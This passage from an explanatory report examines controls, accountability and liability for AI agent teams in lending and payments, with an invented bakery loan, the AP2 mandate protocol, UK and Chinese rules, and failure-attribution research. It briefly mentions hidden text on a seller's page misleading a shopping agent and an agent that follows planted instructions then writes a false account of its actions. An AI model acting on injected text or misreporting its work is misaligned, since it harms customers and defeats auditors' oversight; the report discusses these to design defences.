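| Decisions that changed when the case was worded differently | 33.3% | 26.0% |
| Correct decisions, incomplete files | 33.1% | 38.8% |
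| Deferrals with inadequate reasons, incomplete files | 45.3% | 8.8% |

The improvement came from taking clear-cut cases away from the model; the code did not make the model explain itself better. The code's deferrals automatically receive full marks because they use a template that names the missing information and the relevant threshold. In the second arrangement, about 41% of the deferrals the model wrote itself were still inadequate.

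The 27.3% figure is also uncertain. Its standard deviation is 14 percentage points, about what one would expect from only ten deferrals. The difference between the two arrangements was statistically significant only for incomplete files. A second measure, the average amount of useful information in the deferrals, improved significantly in every condition.

The gates can explain only part of the rise in accuracy. Their code decided 32.7% of the normal cases, so even if the model had previously got every one of those wrong, the gates could have added at most 32.7 percentage points. Accuracy rose by 48.7 points, so at least 16 must come from the remaining mechanisms or some other difference between the arrangements. The researchers also defined the correct answers using rules based partly on the same risk score as the gates, which gives the code an advantage it might not have with real loans.

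The experiment used one model and invented cases, so it can't predict how much a bank would gain, but it does support dividing the work between code and the prompt. Code can check a loan limit, an account number or a missing approval exactly, so these rules belong in the gateway. The prompt remains useful for matters of judgement, such as whether an ice-cream seller's summer income will cover winter repayments. The results for incomplete files also show the limits of code. Most deferrals properly explained what was missing, but 61% of all decisions were wrong.

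### The case for one shared runtime

DCITS argues that firms should build these controls once for all their agents, in a shared runtime. This is the software layer that runs the agents and connects them to their tools and data. The company says it is impractical to build unique identities, least privilege and records of each step separately for every use. If the runtime provides them, each new agent inherits them. Sending every tool request through one gateway is also the only way a firm can notice that an agent has gradually started using more tools. Smaller firms that cannot build such a platform could buy one.

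DCITS sells a runtime of this kind to financial firms in China, and its evidence comes from its own deployments and pilots. Its technical argument is still reasonable, because if the lending and leasing departments each build a gateway, one may omit the check for duplicate payments, and auditors have two systems to examine.

But a shared runtime concentrates risk. One wrong rule could give every agent too much access, and an administrator who controls the runtime could undo the segregation of duties in a few minutes. The bank can reduce this risk by requiring two people to approve any change to the payment rules. It can also keep a separate limit in the payment system, so a fault in the gateway does not expose all the bank's money.

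### When several agents do better than one

Separate permissions are a good reason to use several agents, but a team doesn't necessarily do better work than a single agent. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does in 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement of agents, with the same tools and similar computing budgets. One of the six task sets, Finance Agent, covers the work of an entry-level financial analyst, such as researching a company through news and official filings.

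| Arrangement | Finance tasks solved | All tasks solved | "Error amplification" |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 34.9% | 46.6% | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, whose results a program merely joins | About 55% | 37.0% | 17.2 |
| Peers that discuss their results | 60.9% | 47.7% | 7.8 |
| Central orchestrator | 63.1% | 46.3% | 4.4 |
| Orchestrator and some peer contact | 60.4% | 45.2% | 5.1 |

On the finance tasks, the central teams solved 80.8% more than a single agent. One agent could study the news while another read the filings and a third looked at the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. But overall, across the six task sets, the central teams did no better than a single agent. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, where each step depends on the last, every kind of team did between 39% and 70% worse than a single agent.

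The invented bank can run the credit and fraud checks at the same time, but releasing a payment is a short sequence of steps that extra agents are unlikely to improve. If the bank still separates approval from payment, it does so for security. Teams also need more turns per task. Those with a central orchestrator averaged 27.7, compared with 7.2 for a single agent.

The error figures estimate how much extra computing work coordination failures cause, not how many more wrong answers the agents give. Independent agents could not have given 17 times as many wrong answers, because a single agent already failed on 53.4% of the tasks. Based on the average success rates in the table, independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, and central teams 1.01 times as often. After allowing for other differences between the teams, Kim and colleagues found no significant direct link between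 error amplification and success.

A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) also shows why the figure of 17.2 cannot describe wrong answers. If *n* agents work on separate parts and make independent errors, the team is at most *n* times as likely to fail as one agent, so a team of four fails at most four times as often. A coordinator that catches some of the errors lowers this limit.

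Even the finance results need some caution. Kim and colleagues report that central teams scored 63.6% with Anthropic's models, 74% with Google's and 79% with OpenAI's, which averages 72%. Each company supplied three models, so the score for all models together should match that average, but it is given as 63.1%. Kim and colleagues also report two different single-agent scores for OpenAI's models on these tasks, 46.5% and 39%. Teams probably do perform better than a single agent on finance, since every kind of team did so, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

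The study's best-supported finding is that teams tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45% of the tasks. The strongest models it tested were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which several newer generations have since overtaken. A single agent using a current model may already be above that level on financial work, so the bank should repeat the comparison on its own files before paying for a team.

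Two later papers, neither of which tested financial decisions, reached different results on team size. *Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) found that performance on search tasks kept improving up to 128 agents. The agents shared a store of findings and had no assigned jobs, so a faulty agent simply contributed nothing. This may suit research, but a bank that must define each agent's part can hardly run its lending this way. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that teams building web applications used the least computing per agent at about eight agents.

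*From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a single false statement among the agents and tracked how many adopted it. In chains, the statement passed from one agent to the next. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) shows how to predict this spread by measuring how each agent responds to an error and combining the results across the group. The bank could try a simple version by giving the credit agent turnover figures that are ten times too high. If the agent accepts 90% of them and a later check accepts 30% of those, 27% of the planted errors reach the end.

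### Agents that build and agents that review

*Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes two teams of agents, called "crews", the second of which does the checking. The researchers, at the US card company Discover Financial Services, built both with CrewAI, software that assigns roles to agents. The first crew creates statistical models, for example to detect card fraud. Its agents explore the data, prepare the variables, choose and train a model, evaluate it and write the documentation.

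The second crew does model risk management, the review banks use to check their models. One agent checks whether the documentation meets the rules, and another tries to rebuild the model. Others examine whether the method is sound, analyse the results and write up the review. Each crew has a judge agent, and people can intervene. The researchers tried both crews on data for card fraud, card approvals and the credit risk of a loan portfolio, and report that they worked effectively.

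Rebuilding the model is an especially useful check because it does not depend on one agent's opinion of another's work. If a model is documented as detecting 80% of frauds and the rebuilt version detects 60%, the reviewers know that something is wrong. A judge agent that only reads a well-written report has much less evidence.

Okpala and colleagues also describe an earlier system with two agents for loan documents. One extracted the data, and the other compared sources such as the loan application and the bank statements. Accuracy reached 100% in some tests, but the system used more computing power. The invented bank could also compare sources by having the fraud agent work from the original papers, as the permission table allows, instead of the document agent's summary.

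In their own crews, they set the models' "temperature", which controls how much the output varies, to a low 0.2. This makes the work easier to reproduce, but it also makes a second agent with the same model and question likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

### Whether a checker on the same model is independent

The fraud agent has its own identity and permissions, so the credit agent cannot overrule it. But it may share the credit agent's blind spots, and the bank can measure how often the two make the same mistakes. Suppose the bank gives 1,000 old files with known answers to the credit agent and to a checking agent, and neither sees the other's answer. The credit agent gets 50 files wrong and the checker 60. If their mistakes were unrelated, the number of files that both got wrong would be about:

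1,000 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 3

If the bank finds 30 such files instead, the checker has missed 60% of the credit agent's errors, even though it is wrong on only 6% of files overall. A bank that looked only at the 6% would greatly overestimate the value of the check.

Better models may not solve this. *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, reports that groups of large models agreed almost completely and corrected very few errors, while small models stayed more independent. It attributes this to stronger models writing more persuasive reasons, which the other agents defer to. The checker should therefore reach its own conclusion before it sees the credit agent's. The bank can test how much this matters by giving the checker the same files with and without the credit agent's decision. If the checker finds 40 of the 50 errors without the decision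 and only 15 with it, the bank should hide the decision.

Kim and colleagues mixed different models in 13 teams that searched the web. Compared with teams that used only the stronger model, mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average, and mixed teams of peers scored two points higher, largely because of their stronger member. These tests measured how well the teams completed the searches, so they don't show how many errors a checker running on a different model would catch.

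The draft guide suggests using several judge agents to generate training data and having them assess one another's reasoning before they vote. Voting can correct one judge's mistake, but not a mistake that all the judges share.

A checker that runs on the same model can still catch careless errors, such as a skipped page, but the bank shouldn't count its sign-off as an independent second approval unless a test like the one above supports doing so. Evidence from outside the model is safer. The receiving bank can confirm whose name is on the account, a tax return can confirm the bakery's turnover, and ordinary code can recalculate the repayments.

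## Which people and firms answer for what the agents do

Suppose the credit agent again mistakes a blank field for zero debt, the checker misses the error, and the bank lends the bakery £40,000 that it can't repay. The bank then has to work out which agent went wrong, which person must answer for it, and who bears the loss.

A loan officer who makes a mistake is often the one who answers for it, but an agent never can be. An agent owns nothing, so it can't compensate anyone, and a regulator can't fine it or ban it from the industry. The bank's records may show that the credit agent misread the file, while an executive answers to the regulator and the bank writes off the loan. If a faulty model update caused the misreading, the supplier may owe the bank some of the money.

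Air Canada's website chatbot gave a customer, Jake Moffatt, wrong information about refunds on bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay. A bank that blamed its credit agent would be making the same argument, although the decision doesn't bind courts elsewhere and a chatbot that answers questions is much simpler than a group of lending agents.

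### The user-is-responsible principle

China's NFRA bases its rules on the principle that whoever uses AI is responsible for it. "User" here means the financial institution, not the customer or the employee who types in a request. The NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* hold the institution responsible because it provides the financial service and because it uses the technology.

The institution must assign this responsibility internally. Its board must put a specialised committee in charge of developing and using AI. The institution must also name a lead department and set out how the business, technology and data departments work together. When a model is used for key decisions that affect customers' rights or have a substantial financial effect, a person must review those decisions. The institution must keep the original data, the model's reasoning path and a record of any thresholds the case triggered.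 The NFRA also wants institutions to ensure that opaque models do not make it hard to hold someone responsible for a key process.

A financial institution remains responsible when it buys a model from outside. The NFRA requires it to assess any external model itself, keep a list of approved outsourcing partners, and sign a contract that defines each side's rights and duties on security. If the supplier's model misreads the bakery's accounts, the bank may have a claim under the contract, but it still has to answer to the NFRA.

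The FSB's second practice is similar but less specific. According to DIGIT's summary of the final report, firms should establish clear responsibilities and governance structures for adopting AI and managing its risks. In its June draft, the FSB calls for clear accountabilities throughout the organisation and gives the board and senior management the central role. It leaves each firm to decide which person answers for which agent. Firms that follow the practices must still comply with local law.

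### Named managers under UK law

UK law also makes individuals answerable. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, each senior manager of a bank has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in that manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager personally, but it must show that the manager failed to take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

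A bad loan by the credit agent is therefore not enough to blame anyone. Suppose the agents approve hundreds of unaffordable loans, and the bank breaks its lending rules as a result. An executive who launched the agents after only separate tests, despite a warning about this, would be in a weak position. Even if the bank lost the same amount, an executive would have a good defence if they had insisted on a joint test, started with small loans and acted on the first warning signs.

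The bank's agent inventory lists the head of lending operations as responsible for the payment agent. That person may not be a senior manager in the legal sense, because the regime mainly covers the most senior posts. The bank should therefore also record which executive answers to the regulator, so that neither assumes the other is watching the agents.

David Geale of the FCA has said that individuals in financial firms are "on the hook" for harm to consumers through AI. *AI agents and the SMCR* (2026), an article by the software supplier Aveni, cites this remark from a January report by the House of Commons Treasury Committee and notes that the FCA had yet to explain what being responsible required. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2026), the committee criticised the UK authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year,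 including on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers.

Another law firm, HCR Law, asks whether a manager must understand an AI tool's more complex features or only its general purpose and main features. With several agents, even detailed knowledge of each one may not be enough, because the credit agent's treatment of blank fields becomes dangerous only when the document agent leaves some. A manager can reasonably be expected to know what the agents can do, how they performed together in tests and who can stop them, but hardly to explain the inner workings of a language model.

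A change of manager can also leave a gap in responsibility. Since 24 April 2026, a firm has had 12 weeks to apply for approval of a new senior manager, and the candidate can act in the role until the regulator decides. The FCA says the conduct rules for senior managers apply during that period. Previously, the firm had to both apply and get approval within the 12 weeks. If the executive responsible for lending leaves suddenly, the bank can therefore put a successor in charge of the agents without waiting for approval.

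### What the FCA asked for in November 2026

The FCA has repeatedly said that it does not intend to write rules specifically for AI, as Ropes & Gray note. The expectations it published on 24 November, in the FCA's text on agents, therefore rest on existing law. Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) describes them as a reminder that regulatory obligations remain with the business and its senior managers. By Albu's account, a regulated firm should be able to do the following:

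- Show that it understands how much autonomy its systems have, what risks they create and which controls it needs, both in real time and under stress.
- Meet the Consumer Duty by avoiding foreseeable harm, giving customers the information they need and supporting their financial objectives.
- Identify which of its agents' activities need authorisation, and consider the resilience of its own platforms and those of its commercial partners.
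- Work out how a customer who uses an agent can get help if something goes wrong.
- Consider whether to accept payments from a digital wallet that an agent controls.

The words "under stress" could require a lot of the invented bank. If a loan officer can properly review 40 of the agents' decisions a day, that is enough for a normal day with 35 applications. But if a government scheme brings in 400 in a day, the control fails unless the bank slows the agents down or finds more reviewers.

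The FCA also says that a firm calling itself a technology provider may still need authorisation if its agent provides payment services, credit broking, financial advice or certain other services. Parliament decides which services require authorisation, and the FCA says it will use its powers against unauthorised services if necessary. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that companies could become regulated as their systems become able to arrange borrowing or make investment decisions for consumers.

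Suppose a software company sells the baker an agent that only explains loan terms. A year later, an update lets the agent choose a lender and submit the application, which may count as credit broking. If it does, the company would need authorisation, even though it still sells the same product. The FCA could supervise the company directly once it was authorised. Before the update, the bank might have been the only regulated firm involved.

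The FCA expects AI providers to back up their disclaimers about financial information and advice with operational safeguards. But it leaves firms to assess their own liability for payments that AI agents instruct.

According to the law firm Freshfields (2026), the FCA's Mills Review found that the present framework is a strong foundation but expects several parts of it, including the senior managers regime, to come under pressure as AI becomes more autonomous. The FCA plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology providers, so its expectations may well change.

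### Who should pay when an agent causes a loss

**The firm that uses the agent** is the obvious first candidate to hold responsible. It chose the task, set the permissions and earns the profit, so it has the means and a reason to prevent mistakes. Customers also have a single place to complain. But the firm may have to pay for a defect it had no practical way of finding, given how little the main model providers disclose.

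Only **the developer of the model** can repair the model itself. If the same defect affects 50 banks, one repair by the developer is cheaper than 50 separate workarounds. But the developer may know nothing about a bank's lending process. Treating a blank as zero may do no harm when the model summarises emails, and it was the bank that decided to use the model for credit.

The law doesn't always allow a direct claim against a developer either. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software as a product, but it compensates individuals for harm such as injury, property damage or loss of data. A purely financial loss, such as the bank's bad loan, is not enough for a claim under it.

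**The supplier** can accept liability under its contract for specific failures. The bank might negotiate 30 days' notice of model updates and compensation if the supplier makes an unannounced change. Such terms are more precise than a general law could be, because both sides know what the bank is buying. But large suppliers have more bargaining power than most banks and usually limit what they will pay. If an unannounced update leads to £2 million in loan losses and the contract limits compensation to a year's fees of £300,000, the bank can recover at most 15% of its loss from the supplier.

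Regulators could gain more direct influence over such suppliers. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Treasury Committee wanted the major AI and cloud providers designated under the UK's critical third parties regime. Designation would let regulators set requirements for the services those providers supply to the financial sector, but the bank would still have to rely on its contract to recover the £2 million.

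**The customer who authorised an agent** also has some responsibility. If the baker could disown every purchase that turned out badly, no seller could rely on an agent's order. The baker also chose the agent and set its spending limit. But few customers can judge whether an agent is reliable, and a dishonest seller might manipulate it with text that the customer never sees. The case for holding the customer liable is also much weaker if the agent exceeded its limits.

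When a bank's own agents cause a loss, it is probably best for the bank to compensate the customer first and then claim what it can from the supplier. The customer doesn't have to find out which component failed, and the bank has a reason to test its agents and negotiate a better contract. This works less well when the customer uses their own agent, because the bank didn't choose that agent and can't test or repair it.

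### What a signed payment mandate proves

When agents belong to different owners, each party needs evidence of what the others agreed to. In September 2025, Google and more than 60 other organisations announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), open technical rules for providing that evidence. AP2 uses mandates, which are cryptographically signed digital documents. If anyone changes the price in a mandate after signing, the signature no longer matches.

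Suppose the baker asks a personal agent to find a quiet dough mixer for no more than £600. In the protocol's original design, a purchase with the baker present works roughly like this:

1. The baker's agent passes the request to the seller's agent and receives an offer.
2. The seller signs a cart that lists the exact mixer, the price of £580 and the delivery terms.
3. The baker's agent obtains a payment method from the baker's digital wallet.
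4. The baker sees the final cart on a trusted screen and signs it with a key on their phone. This creates the "cart mandate".
5. The card network and the bank that issued the card receive a "payment mandate", which indicates that an agent took part and whether the baker was present.
6. The card issuer approves the payment, refuses it or asks the baker for further confirmation.

If the baker wants the agent to buy the mixer later without asking again, the baker signs an "intent mandate". This describes the product and sets conditions such as the maximum price, the permitted sellers and an expiry date. The seller can still require the baker to confirm the final cart. Without that confirmation, the mandate is proof of what the baker allowed, but not that the baker approved this particular mixer.

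| Party | Evidence | What it helps to prove | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | Cart with the baker's signature | The baker's key approved this mixer at £580 | Whether the baker was holding the phone |
| Baker | Cart with the seller's signature | The seller offered this mixer on these terms | Whether the mixer works properly |
| Card issuer | Payment mandate | The seller's side declared that an agent took part | Whether the agent chose sensibly |
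| Provider of the baker's agent | Intent mandate | The baker set these limits | What the baker meant by "quiet" |

Some disputes become easy to settle. If the seller charges £680 for a £580 cart, the signed cart shows the difference. If the agent spends £900 under a £600 mandate, it has clearly exceeded its authority, and the remaining question is who should have stopped the payment.

Other disputes remain. The agent might buy a noisy mixer for £580 because hidden text on the seller's page described it as silent. Every signature would be genuine, and the purchase would be within every limit the software can check. The baker would say the agent got it wrong, the agent's provider would blame the seller, and the seller would cite the mandate. A thief who can unlock the baker's phone could also produce a valid signature.

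The protocol supplies evidence for such disputes, but the law, the contracts and the card network's rules determine who pays. Under the UK's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a provider must normally refund a payment that the customer didn't authorise, and a record that someone used the customer's payment credentials doesn't necessarily prove authorisation. The baker therefore has a good case after the theft. The dispute over the noisy mixer is harder, because the baker authorised the agent to spend up to £600 and objects only to how it used that authority.

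### Common rules for agent payments

A mandate is useful only if the other parties can read and verify it. If each payment company developed its own format, a seller might have to support five kinds of mandate, and the same mistake could leave the customer liable on one platform and the seller on another.

The People's Bank of China, the central bank, wants to avoid this fragmentation. Caixin's *AI Agent Payment Risks Catch PBOC's Eye* (2026) reported on 28 August that the bank was pressing the industry to agree on common rules for AI agent payments. The bank is concerned about the security of automated decisions and wants China to have global influence over the technology. Pursuing that influence could undermine the effort to avoid fragmentation if China and other countries adopt incompatible standards. A Chinese shopper's agent might then be unable to prove its authority to a British seller.

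In the UK, the four regulators in the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) have started from existing law. They are the FCA and the regulators for competition, data protection and communications. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026), their statement of 30 October, explains how current legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. In November, the DRCF (2026) also wrote to ministers about what it expects of firms that bring such agents to market.

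The two approaches can work together. Existing law can determine whether the baker gets a refund for the noisy mixer, and a common format would make it easier to prove what the baker had allowed. But the format wouldn't establish how to divide a loss when everyone followed the rules, so the payment industry or regulators would have to agree on that separately.

### Whether a named manager has any real control

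Critics of personal accountability can argue that it blames managers for decisions they can't control. If a bank's agents decide 400 loans a day and a proper review of each takes five minutes, reviewing them all would take more than 33 hours, which is too much for one manager. The manager also can't see inside the supplier's model. Madeleine Clare Elish, who studied accidents involving automated systems, called this position a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper. The nearest person absorbs the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

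Accountability becomes harder to trace as agents become more autonomous, according to the law firm TLT. TLT summarises a spectrum from the Mills Review that runs from people using AI as a tool to people only monitoring agents that act continuously within agreed limits. At the autonomous end, an executive answers for thousands of decisions that no person made.

One reply is that accountability gives the manager a reason to refuse an unsafe deployment. A project team under pressure to launch may accept weak tests, but an executive whose career is at stake is more likely to ask whether the agents have worked together on incomplete files. The "reasonable steps" test also weakens the objection, because it doesn't require the manager to check every loan. The manager can take many of the necessary steps before launch, by setting loan limits, requiring tests and arranging for someone to stop the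 agents if needed.

This reply depends on whether the manager can actually refuse. Suppose the executive for lending answers for the agents, but the technology department controls model updates and the chief executive has already promised investors a launch date. The executive can object, but the update still goes ahead. Accountability then provides someone to blame but does little for safety. To avoid this, the bank should let the executive block an update, give them direct access to test results and pay for the reviewers they need. If the bank denies a request from the executive, it should record who denied it, so that that person answers for the decision.

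Personal accountability can also make managers too cautious. An executive who could be penalized for a harmful agent but gains little from a useful one may reject a fraud-detection agent that would have protected customers. Others may approve a weak system and collect signed documents to defend themselves later.

There is little direct evidence of how often any of this happens. Few UK firms let agents act largely on their own. That may be because managers refuse risky deployments, but it may also be because the agents are unreliable or expensive. Data on how many proposed deployments senior managers rejected or changed, and why, would be more informative.

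## Finding which agent caused a failure, and failures no single agent caused

The bank is responsible for a bad loan whichever agent made the mistake, but its staff still have to find it. Otherwise they may fix the wrong agent, or blame a supplier whose model worked properly. In the earlier example of the blank debt field, suppose the bakery already owed £25,000 to another lender. The credit agent treated the blank as zero, the checking agent missed the error, and the bank lost £30,000 when the bakery stopped paying.

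### What the log must hold

The final loan record may show only "existing debt: £0". From that figure alone, nobody can tell whether the bakery hid the debt, the document agent misread the accounts or the credit agent misunderstood a blank field. To reconstruct the decision, the bank needs at least the following:

| What to record | In the bakery's case | What investigators can check |
|---|---|---|
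| Inputs | The accounts and bank statements as the bakery sent them | Whether the debt appeared in the papers |
| Messages between agents | The file the document agent passed on | Whether the credit agent received a blank or a zero |
| Tool calls | The credit agent's query to a credit register, and the reply | Whether the agent looked for other debts |
| Versions | The model, prompts, tools and permissions in use that day | Whether a recent change caused the mistake |
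| Approvals | Who or what approved the loan, when, and on what information | Whether the checker saw the blank field |

The bank has to store messages exactly as the agents sent them. If its database turns a blank into a zero when it saves the file, the most important evidence is lost. The tool gateway should write the log of tool calls, because an agent that has followed hidden instructions in a forged document could also write a false account of what it did. An agent's explanation is worth keeping, but it is more text from the same model and doesn't prove what led to the decision.

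The NFRA's *Guiding Opinions* require institutions to keep the data and reasoning behind key decisions, and to keep logs for at least as long as the related business lasts. The rule on logs comes right after an instruction to record how models are developed, changed and trained, so it may not cover every message between agents. A careful bank would still keep those messages for the same period, because the NFRA also wants responsibility to be traceable through the whole process.

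The period is only a minimum. If a five-year loan ends in 2031 and the borrower complains in 2032, a bank that deleted its logs on the last day of the loan can't explain its decision. A version number is also of limited use if the supplier has withdrawn that version and nobody can run it.

The logs will contain names, phone numbers and account details. The NFRA forbids institutions from using such personal data to train or optimise generative models, so a bank that wants to train its own fault-finding model on old logs has to remove the personal data first.

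### How well software can find the cause

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, tested whether a language model could find the agent that caused a failure. They collected 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems that tried to answer general questions, for example by searching the web or reading files. One was Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, and an algorithm had assembled the rest.

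Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible and the step where it made the "decisive error", a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. If there were several such mistakes, they chose the earliest. The labelling took them 84 hours in total, and each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels before they discussed them.

The researchers then gave the logs to GPT-4o, a model that newer ones have long since overtaken, and tried three methods. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. The table averages the results for both kinds of system, with and without the correct answer to the original question:

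| Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Step by step | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Repeated halving | 40.5% | 13.6% |

The best scores were 53.5% for finding the responsible agent and 14.2% for finding the decisive step, and they came from different methods. The step score was less than three percentage points better than guessing. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

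Later methods do much better. Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, found the right agent in 72.3% of the same 184 failures and the exact step in 52.7%. Their method works roughly like this:

1. It links each step to the earlier steps whose instructions or results it uses.
2. It marks steps that may have broken the requirements of the task.
3. It traces where each suspicious step got its information and which later steps relied on it.
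4. It compares the suspicious steps and chooses the earliest one whose correction would probably have led to success.

In one example, a web agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, an assistant overlooked one film in it at step 16, and the system gave the wrong total at step 19. The method correctly identified step 16 as the cause. With the same newer model, GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once found only 17.9% of the steps that caused failures, while the best of the seven other methods tested found 43.5%. The new method scored about nine percentage points higher than that.

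A similar method by Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. Using GPT-4o, it found the step that caused the failure in 32.8% of cases from the hand-designed system and 50% from the generated ones, or about 45% of all 184 failures.

Tracing where information came from doesn't show whether an agent used it properly. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which a program correctly named two towns and the next agent misread one of them. Its method therefore checks whether the recipient in a handoff between agents kept the meaning of what it received. These checks raised step-level accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points on the four data sets where the effect was measured. The bakery's case needs this kind of check because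 the document agent's blank was correct and the credit agent misread it.

Deng and colleagues report even higher scores on a newer test, Who&When Pro: 85.4% for identifying the agent and 80.3% for the step. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's makers planted an error in each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the labels more reliable, but a single planted error in an otherwise sound run may be easier to find than the cause of a natural failure. The test also includes runs with a single agent, which *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out because methods already solve nearly all of them.

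The position of the mistakes can also distort the scores. If most mistakes in a collection occur early, a program that always picks an early step will score well without reading the log. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore measures how much a method improves on a guess based on position alone. It also notes that many collections assume a single clear cause and include only part of the log, and that using the full log can change the results.

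None of these tests used lending decisions. Even with 52.7% accuracy, a bank would start its investigation at the wrong step almost half the time. That accuracy is still useful for deciding where to look first, but it is too low to support a claim against a supplier. The methods may be more reliable over many failures. In the hand-designed system, all three original methods correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often, although a program that always named the busiest agent might have done so too.

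The bank can get better evidence by rerunning the case in a test environment. Suppose the credit agent approves the bakery's loan in 18 of 20 runs when the debt field is blank, but in only one of 20 when staff enter the true figure of £25,000. The bank then has good reason to think the blank led to the approval. It should run each version many times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question.

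### Dividing a loss between two causes

In the bakery's case, the bank loses money only if the credit agent misreads the blank and the checker misses the error. By the usual test, an agent is to blame if the loss would not have happened without its mistake. Both agents meet this test, but it doesn't show how to divide the £30,000 between them.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, offers one way to divide it. The bank adds the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and notes how much each one increases the loss:

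| Order | Credit agent's mistake adds | Checker's mistake adds |
|---|---|---|
| Credit agent first | £0 | £30,000 |
| Checker first | £30,000 | £0 |
| Average | £15,000 | £15,000 |

Now suppose that either of two mistakes would have been enough to cause the bad loan. The document agent reads the bakery's turnover of £84,000 as £840,000, and the credit agent treats the missing debt figure as zero. If staff correct only one mistake, the bank still makes the loan because of the other, so under the usual test, neither agent caused the loss.

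The definition of a decisive error also fails here. Liao and colleagues correct one step and let the rest of the run continue. When either of two mistakes is enough to cause the failure, correcting only one doesn't lead to success, so the log contains no decisive error. The Shapley value still works, because whichever mistake is counted first now adds the whole £30,000, and each mistake's average is again £15,000.

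The shares are not always equal. Suppose the document agent leaves a bank loan blank and a faulty register search leaves an equipment lease blank. Either hidden debt is enough to make the new loan unaffordable, but the loss occurs only if the credit agent treats blanks as zero. The three mistakes can be arranged in six orders. The credit agent's mistake completes the loss in four of them and each blank does so in one, so the credit agent's share is £20,000 and each blank's share is £5,000.

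In general, the share of a mistake *i* among *n* mistakes is:

share of *i* = average over all *n*! orders of (loss once *i* is added − loss just before)

To calculate this, the bank has to know what would have happened with every combination of mistakes. Three mistakes give eight combinations and ten give 1,024, and each combination may need many test runs. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) notes that researchers could extend the usual search for one agent and one step to several interacting causes, but the bank would still have to decide which causes to include. If it adds the bakery's failure to mention its debt, every share may change. The calculation also leaves out duties, and the bank may reasonably be harsher on a checker whose only job was to catch the mistake. A contract may also already divide the loss in another way.

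### When nobody is responsible, or several are

The bank can also examine its approval procedure before anything goes wrong. In *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, Jiang and Naumov (2025) use "responsible" to mean only that a participant could have prevented an outcome whatever the others did. A responsibility gap is a bad outcome for which no participant is responsible in this sense, and diffusion of responsibility means that at least two participants are.

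Suppose the credit agent decides first, the fraud agent sees its decision, and the bank pays only if both agree:

| What happens | Who could have prevented it alone | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Both agree and the bank pays | Credit agent and fraud agent | Diffusion |
| The credit agent approves, the fraud agent holds the file | Fraud agent | One responsible agent |
| The credit agent refuses | Neither | Gap |

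In the last row, the credit agent isn't responsible even though it refused the loan, because it couldn't have guaranteed that the customer got the money. The fraud agent might still have held the file. Jiang and Naumov mention another definition, under which the credit agent would be responsible for the refusal because its action ensured that outcome. A bank should therefore decide which definition it means before it claims that its procedure has no gaps.

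A rule that requires two approvals thus spreads responsibility for bad payments and can leave nobody responsible for unjust refusals. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, find the same pattern in the rule for launching American nuclear missiles, which requires the president to give an order and two officers to turn their keys at the same time. Any one of the three could prevent a launch, but none could guarantee one alone.

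In a second paper, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) prove that any procedure that never allows diffusion is an "elected dictatorship". Every route through such a procedure reaches a point where some participant is a dictator, meaning that it can bring about any of the possible outcomes, whatever the others do. The dictator may be a different participant on each route. If a procedure without diffusion has only two participants, one of them must be a dictator from the start.

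In the lending example, suppose a loan officer makes the final decision and can approve or refuse. If the credit agent could have refused the loan earlier, then both of them could have prevented a bad loan, and responsibility is diffuse. To avoid this, the bank must let those who act earlier choose only who decides, without ruling out any outcome that remains open to a later decision-maker.

The reverse is not true, because an elected dictatorship can still allow diffusion. Naumov and Tao use American legislation as an example and treat Congress as a single participant. Congress is a dictator, since it can reject a bill or pass it over the president's veto. But if the president vetoes a bill and Congress does not override the veto, either could have made the bill law, so both are responsible for its failure.

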